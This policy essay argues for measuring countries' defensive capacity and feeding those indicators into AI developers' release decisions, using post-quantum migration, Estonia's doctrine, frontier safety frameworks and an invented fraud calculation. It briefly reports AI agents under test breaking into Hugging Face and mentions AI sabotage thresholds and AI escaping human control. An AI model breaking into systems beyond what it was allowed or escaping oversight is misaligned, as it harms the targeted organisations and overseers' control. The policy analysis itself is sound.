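An assessor who recorded only "2030" as the American deadline for moving to quantum-resistant encryption would overstate what the United States has promised. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. The instructions to agencies are less demanding. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires them to reduce as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030, but allows until 2035 for systems that are not a priority. The dates may also change again. *NIST starts the countdown to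 retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the migration deadlines that NIST set out in October, but by early December NIST was planning a faster timetable.

National figures for progress towards post-quantum encryption are much harder to find than deadlines. *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (Geller, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office found in October 2026 that agencies were failing to prepare. Their migration plans were due about two weeks later, and they should already have begun listing their systems. An official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* described agencies as ranging from unprepared to partly prepared.

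The most encouraging number comes from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic. In October 2025 it reported that more than half of the human traffic on its network used post-quantum key agreement, largely because browser makers and Cloudflare had switched it on for everyone. A country could therefore score well on web traffic because its citizens have new phones, even if its tax office has done nothing to move its own systems to post-quantum cryptography.

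### Turning migration into an indicator

A better indicator is the share of a government's priority systems that have moved:

share migrated = priority systems moved ÷ priority systems identified

This share can fall when an agency learns of more systems that it needs to move. If an agency knows of 200 priority systems and has moved 100, its share is 50%. If an automated scan then finds another 200 that nobody had listed, the share drops to 25%. Reporting both numbers as well as the share would remove most of the incentive to avoid looking for unlisted systems. Vought's memorandum asks agencies to build automated inventories, where possible with dashboards that track their progress, so the United States may soon have the data.

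Key agreement and signatures need separate figures because delay affects them differently. American officials have warned for years that foreign intelligence agencies are storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Moving a system to new key agreement protects the messages it sends from then on, but not those already copied, so each year of delay adds to the messages that can never be protected. Delay in replacing signatures matters mainly once an attacker can forge them.

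The share migrated is also a good measure only if the new algorithms are safe. In the same week as the government's warning, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum standards. Using the result would almost certainly require a quantum computer and enormous computing power, and NIST remains confident in both standards. But Otto reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. New flaws are normal in this field. According to CyberScoop, the head of NIST's post-quantum work said that every round of evaluation had led to the removal of at least one algorithm.

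A country also needs *cryptographic agility*, the ability to replace an algorithm with little disruption. In an agile system, a settings file specifies the algorithm, so an administrator can change it without waiting for new software. In other systems, programmers have written the algorithm into the code, or a manufacturer has built it into equipment that nobody can update. An agency that moved 90% of its systems by writing ML-KEM into the code would score well but have to start again if ML-KEM failed.

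Agencies could measure cryptographic agility with a drill. An outside team would pick 50 services at random, order a change of algorithm, and count how many were working normally with the new one a week later. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to make all their systems agile but does not require such a drill, so an official can report agility based on a design document.

### What Estonia and Carnegie would have a country measure

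In Estonia's doctrine of June 2026, Raieste and colleagues divide the country's systems into three tiers by how long each can be down. The top tier, which they call the Minimum Viable State, can be down for only minutes. It includes population registers, control of the electricity grid, hospital systems and the settlement of payments between banks. The middle tier, which includes services such as taxes and ports, can run in a reduced form for hours or days. The bottom tier is the wider economy, which has to meet basic security standards.

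A function belongs in the top tier only if there is no acceptable way to run it in a reduced form, a rule that keeps politically popular services off the list. For each function, the government would keep a register of its dependencies, their suppliers, where those suppliers are based, and what the country would use instead. Raieste and colleagues call a fallback that nobody has run "a hope", so the government would also practise using the alternative on a published schedule.

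An assessor could turn this into three measures: the share of top-tier functions with a complete entry in the register, the share for which staff have run the fallback in the past year, and the time each fallback took compared with its limit. A good result for the tax office would not make up for a bad one at the central bank, whereas points in the ITU index can offset each other. Because each government writes its own list, a country could report a perfect score by putting five easy functions in the top tier. Comparing countries would therefore require a common minimum list.

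*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examines the use of AI in infrastructure and focuses more on ordinary failures than on attacks. When a bank's AI model fails, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but a failure in the control system of a power or water company could cut off supplies. The paper compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with.

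Their argument suggests measuring how many essential functions already depend on AI and how many of those rely on the same few companies. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* similarly calls for mapping the infrastructure behind AI and stress-testing it to find out whether one failure would spread.

Estonia's register could miss the mutual dependence between AI and infrastructure that Pendleton and colleagues emphasise. A grid operator might use AI to balance supply and demand, while the data centre that runs the AI gets its power from that grid. After a blackout, each would need the other to restart. A register that lists only direct suppliers would include the AI company but not its dependence on the grid, so the government would have to trace dependencies for several steps.

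Organisations can also lose the people who know how to do the work by hand. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually, which leaves fewer chances for anyone to step in. A paper-based fallback that worked in 2026 may fail in 2031 because the staff who knew the procedure have left. Regular rehearsals would reveal this only after the skills had gone. Counting the staff qualified to run each function by hand would give earlier warning.

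The two papers also differ on dependence on AI companies. Raieste and colleagues think the model is not the strategic asset, and that a state should worry more about the custom systems it builds around it. This is reasonable if a government can replace one model with another in a few days, but less reassuring if the alternatives all run in the same company's data centres. Pendleton and colleagues worry about this kind of concentration. A power company could test both concerns by disconnecting its AI supplier's systems, under supervision, on a Sunday when demand is low, and recording whether its staff or a second supplier can keep the grid stable.

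## Using capacity indicators alongside model evaluations

Capacity indicators reduce harm only if they change someone's decision. The developer's decision about when to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards has the widest reach. Most large developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links the tested abilities of their most capable models to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies' policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development.

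The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic policies already rely on assumptions about how well society can defend itself, and Google uses one to argue against stronger security. But the policies' main provisions do not require anyone to measure those defences, and they apply the same thresholds to every country.

### What developers have promised

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for several kinds of risk. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends partly on the victims' defences, so in principle a model would have to be more capable to reach this level in a better-defended world. Google does not explain how it would account for defences.

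Google relies more explicitly on society's defences when choosing safeguards. For a model at the cyber level, it recommends security against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It accepts that powerful states might also want to steal the model, but thinks that "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" probably make costlier security unnecessary. It makes a similar argument about models that manipulate people. The framework cites no measurements of these defences. The cyber assumption looks optimistic for hospitals and other places with old systems, given how slowly organisations patch their software.

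A model can also affect society's capacity to absorb risks. Google recommends stronger security for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, partly because its theft could reduce society's ability to adapt to and govern AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other things, the harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Society's ability to recover therefore helps determine which risks OpenAI tracks. OpenAI leaves out persuasion, partly because it believes many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". That may be right, but it leaves open what OpenAI should do if a country lacks those solutions.

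OpenAI's higher cyber threshold, "Critical", depends on how well defended the targets are. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. This is a sensible test of an exceptional attacker, but a model that falls well short of it could still cripple a hospital that runs ten-year-old software.

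Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks that remain after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify those risks. The report must include any other factors material to the analysis, which could include national defences, but the policy does not specifically require them.

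According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of the policy were stricter in that they committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

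### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice probably offers the best opportunity to use capacity indicators. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

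Before releasing a model, a company that signs the code must evaluate it and gather information that does not depend on the model, for example from incident records, expert interviews or surveys of vulnerable groups. It must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may, for example, give a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. Any estimate of damage in euros depends on assumptions about the victims' defences, so a survey of hospital backups would be relevant evidence.

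The company compares its estimates with risk tiers. It must define these tiers in terms of model capabilities, but may also use risk estimates or "other suitable metrics". It can release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk they accept but must set the criteria in advance. A company that wanted to count strong national defences in its favour would therefore have to include them in its criteria before it knew whether they would help it launch a particular model.

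The company must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. A capacity indicator would fit well here. For example, a company could commit to reconsider its case if independent tests found that fewer than 60% of hospitals could restore their records from backup within a week. The code allows such a condition but does not specifically require one.

| Document | Can society's defences affect the threshold? | Can they affect safeguards? | Can they affect release? |
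|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Indirectly, through expected harm | Yes, Google cites assumed defences as a reason against costlier security | Indirectly, through the record of past incidents |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Indirectly, through how well defended the targets are | No explicit rule | Only through OpenAI's description of the threat |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Possibly, as another relevant factor |
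| EU code | Optional, as an additional metric | Possibly, for example through tools offered to defenders | Yes, if the company includes them in its risk estimate |

All three companies also consider what their rivals have released. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Developers have therefore written more detailed rules for responding to a competitor's weak safeguards than to a country's weak defences.

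### One model in two countries

An invented example shows how capacity indicators could enter a risk assessment before release, as Gandhi and colleagues propose.

Countries A and B each face 10,000 attempted frauds a year. Without any defences, 2% would succeed. A new model writes more convincing messages and raises this to 4%. Banks, police and wary customers stop 90% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed in A and 50% in B. Each fraud that gets through costs $100,000.

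added harm = attempts × rise in undefended success rate × share not stopped × loss per fraud

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed without defences, before the model | 200 | 200 |
| Would succeed without defences, with the model | 400 | 400 |
| Share of these that defences stop | 90% | 50% |
| Actually succeed, before the model | 20 | 100 |
| Actually succeed, with the model | 40 | 200 |
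| Added harm per year | $2 million | $10 million |

The model has the same evaluation result in both countries but does five times as much additional harm in B. Only one of the four inputs comes from testing the model.

| Input | Where it comes from | Main reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Police and bank records | Victims underreport fraud, and cheaper fraud may lead to more attempts |
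| Rise from 2% to 4% | Model evaluation | Test subjects may behave differently from real victims, and criminals may get more out of the model than testers did |
| Share that defences stop | Capacity indicators | Most data come from older kinds of fraud, and unnoticed frauds are missing |
| Loss per fraud | Bank and insurance records | A few very large cases can dominate the average |

OpenAI treats the result of any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. How much harm a society's defences stop is probably even less certain, since few countries measure it and past capacity scores have a mixed record of predicting losses.

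Suppose the true rise in the success rate could be anywhere from one to three percentage points, and that defences stop between 85% and 95% of frauds in A and between 30% and 70% in B. The added harm is then between $0.5 million and $4.5 million in A and between $3 million and $21 million in B. Although these ranges overlap, B's added harm is between 2 and 14 times A's whatever the true rise, because both countries face the same model and an error in its evaluation changes both figures in the same proportion. Rough capacity data can therefore show which country needs more help even when the total damage is very uncertain.

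Small errors in measuring defences matter most where those defences are strong. If A actually stops 85% of frauds instead of 90%, its added harm is 50% higher than estimated. The same five-point error for B would make its added harm only 10% higher than estimated. A developer that wants to rely on a country's strong defences therefore needs particularly accurate measurements of them.

The formula also assumes that the model does not weaken the defences themselves. Suppose A's banks catch many frauds by spotting bad grammar, and the new model writes grammatically. If the share of frauds they stop falls from 90% to 80%, successful frauds rise from 20 to 80, and the added harm is $6 million instead of $2 million. Evaluators could check for this by testing the model against the filters banks use, which would be more informative than testing each separately.

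These estimates could change whether a developer adopts a safeguard. Suppose a stricter safeguard would halve the rise in the success rate but block $2 million worth of legitimate use in each country. It would prevent $1 million of harm in A and $5 million in B, so it would be worth adopting only in B. If the developer had to use the same setting in both countries, the safeguard would still be worth adopting, because it would prevent $6 million of harm and block $4 million worth of legitimate use.

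Improving B's defences is another option. Raising the share stopped from 50% to 60% would save $4 million a year once the model is released. The stricter safeguard would save more, at $5 million, but better defences would also protect B from other companies' models and from human fraudsters.

This fraud would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same calculation could apply to a disaster on that scale, but with much worse data, because nobody has annual figures for AI-assisted biological attacks like those banks can collect on fraud.

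### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

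All 11 partners named at launch have their headquarters in the United States, so Anthropic appears to have chosen them for the reach of their software rather than because any country's defences were weak. People in other countries still benefit, because they use the same software and can install the resulting patches. But a partner that makes an operating system has no particular reason to inspect a records system that only Kenyan hospitals use, or the code that runs Latvia's tax office.

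The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of how much safer anyone became, because customers still have to install the patches. Countries that patch most slowly will probably benefit last.

OpenAI later staged a release in a similar way. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. The month before, other AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Because of both developments, the company slowed its work on new models and paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

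On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version for everyone else would refuse many requests for help with hacking. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, this version refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

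Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that selected organisations would get Astra first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days". Defenders therefore had very little time before the model reached the public, and their main advantage was access to functions that other users did not get.

Neither company published a level of defence it would require before widening access. A release properly timed to defensive capacity would have such a condition. For example, a developer might wait until software makers had patched 90% of the serious flaws the model found, and hospitals and power companies in a broad sample of countries had installed 80% of those patches. The developer would also need a latest release date or an independent judge, because otherwise one slow software maker could delay the release indefinitely. But without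 any condition, outsiders can't tell whether the head start was long enough.

### How long there is to adapt

The case for timing releases this way draws heavily on policy researcher Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists or criminals cause a catastrophe, but argues that trying to keep dangerous abilities from them indefinitely would fail.

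The argument depends on the difference between the best model available and a fixed level of ability. The best model gets more expensive to train every year, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford to train one. But once a model can do something, such as help a novice attack a power grid, the cost of producing another model that can do the same falls quickly. Blocking that ability permanently would mean monitoring more people as the computing power required falls, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer.

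Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to train infrastructure operators, build defensive tools with the best models, plan for recovery from major cyberattacks, monitor diseases and stockpile protective equipment. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability or by forecasting it earlier. Model evaluations can help with forecasting: if they show that an ability is close, society can start preparing before anyone has it.

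Estimates of the delay depend on what counts as wide availability. Toner wrote that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. These figures are compatible, because many downloadable models are still too large for a home computer. The shorter estimate is more relevant to a well-funded criminal group, which can rent computers. Both estimates describe general trends, and the delay for a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, could be longer or shorter.

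Having 12 months' warning rather than 3 makes a big difference to patching. If organisations kept fixing half of their remaining serious flaws every 55 days, they would still have about a third of them after three months but only 1% after a year. Many other defences take much longer, and a new vaccine factory or a degree programme for security staff will not be ready within a year of a warning.

When a developer delays a model's release, capacity indicators can show whether a country is likely to strengthen its defences in time. The delay is roughly the same for every country, but one may need four months to secure its hospitals and another three years. Measuring defences again halfway through the delay would also show whether they were improving. A six-month delay achieves little if patching and backups are no better at the end.

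Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances too quickly or if someone suddenly finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument covers only misuse by people. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would protect society from AI systems that escape human control, which SCAF also leaves out.

### Weak links and downloadable models

Judging risk country by country can miss harm that crosses borders. If an AI-assisted attacker releases a contagious disease where disease surveillance is worst, even excellent laboratories elsewhere will notice it only after it has spread. Attackers can also move to easier targets. In the fraud example, the two countries together lose $24 million a year after the model is released, but they would lose $40 million if the criminals who had targeted A switched to B.

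For a hazard that spreads, the least prepared country may matter most. This is a good reason not to average countries' scores, and not to let strong defences in rich countries justify weaker safeguards on a model that could help make biological weapons. It is also a reason to measure capacity, because somebody has to find out which country is least prepared. Richer countries also have a selfish reason to pay for disease surveillance there.

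Capacity indicators cannot help a developer limit a downloadable model to places that are ready for it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or restrict who uses it, but once the developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them to any country.

Capacity indicators can still help a developer decide whether and when to publish a model. That decision should consider the places least able to absorb the risks, as well as the developer's home market. Publication by one company can also weaken the rules for others. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitments if at least one downloadable model is more capable. The exemption makes sense because there is less reason to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded. But it means that a single careless release could lower safeguards across the industry,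 and society would then have to rely more on its own defences.

### Fairness and access

Countries with weak defences are often poor, and they may have the most to gain from cheap medical advice or automatic translation. If developers withheld models from countries with low scores, people there would lose these benefits because their governments had failed to prepare. They would also lose tools for improving their defences. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

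Restricting ordinary users by country would often fail to protect that country from cybercrime, because a user's location is a poor guide to the victim's. The criminals who defraud people in B may live in A or elsewhere. Blocking B's residents from using the model would stop only the local criminals who obey the restriction, probably few of them, and would not affect criminals abroad.

A low score is a better reason to give a country's defenders more access. A developer could offer its strongest security tools first to national response teams and hospital groups in places with poor patching, along with money and staff to help use them. An attacker who broke into a badly protected response team's systems could steal its access, but the developer could reduce that risk by running the tool itself and sending the team only the flaws the tool finds.

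### Who pays for resilience

Developers might use society's resilience as an excuse to do less themselves. Google already cites expected social defences as a reason not to spend more on protecting its models from theft. A company gains if schools, hospitals and taxpayers pay to prepare for its products, especially if it can then release them sooner.

The concern is more serious because developers fund work on resilience. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic have both committed money for work on society's ability to adapt, and Google was the main partner of an index that counts AI adoption as resilience. Researchers who depend on such money may hesitate to report that a country is unready for a sponsor's next model. Project Glasswing's credits pay for valuable security work, but they also introduce potential customers to Anthropic's product.

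The reply is that society needs these defences whatever any one developer does, because other companies will release similar models and some attackers will use no AI at all. It also seems fair for companies that profit from AI to pay part of the cost. Refusing their money would leave many hospitals with the same outdated software and fewer people to fix it.

The danger is greatest when a company both funds the defences and uses them to justify weaker safeguards. A developer could avoid this by giving money to an independent fund, without having any say over the results, and by counting a defence in its risk assessment only after outsiders had tested it. Under Anthropic's policy, organisations that review its risk reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. The same rule would make sense for anyone who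 scores a country's readiness for a new model.

Because the evidence that capacity scores predict losses is weak, developers should for now use them mainly as a reason to add protection. A low score is a reasonable basis for an extra safeguard or more help, because if the score is wrong, the developer has mostly wasted some money. If a developer removes a safeguard because of a high score that turns out to be wrong, any resulting harm falls on the public.

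### When the model changes the score

AI also changes the defences an assessor is trying to measure. Suppose B's banks use the new model to detect fraud and raise the share of frauds they stop from 50% to 80%. The model still doubles the number of frauds that would succeed without defences, from 200 to 400, but only 80 get through, down from 100 before its release. B's annual losses fall from $10 million to $8 million. An assessor who assumed the banks still stopped 50% would have predicted a rise to $20 million.

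The change can also make things worse if the banks dismiss their fraud investigators because the AI does so well. An indicator that records only the share of frauds stopped would improve steadily until the AI failed.

A score from before the release is therefore only a starting point. Anthropic has to publish risk reports every three to six months, and companies that follow the EU code must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year after putting a model on the market. They could update the capacity data on the same schedules, prioritizing the sectors that adopt AI fastest. For the banks in B, that would mean measuring the share of frauds they stop with the AI and during a day without it.
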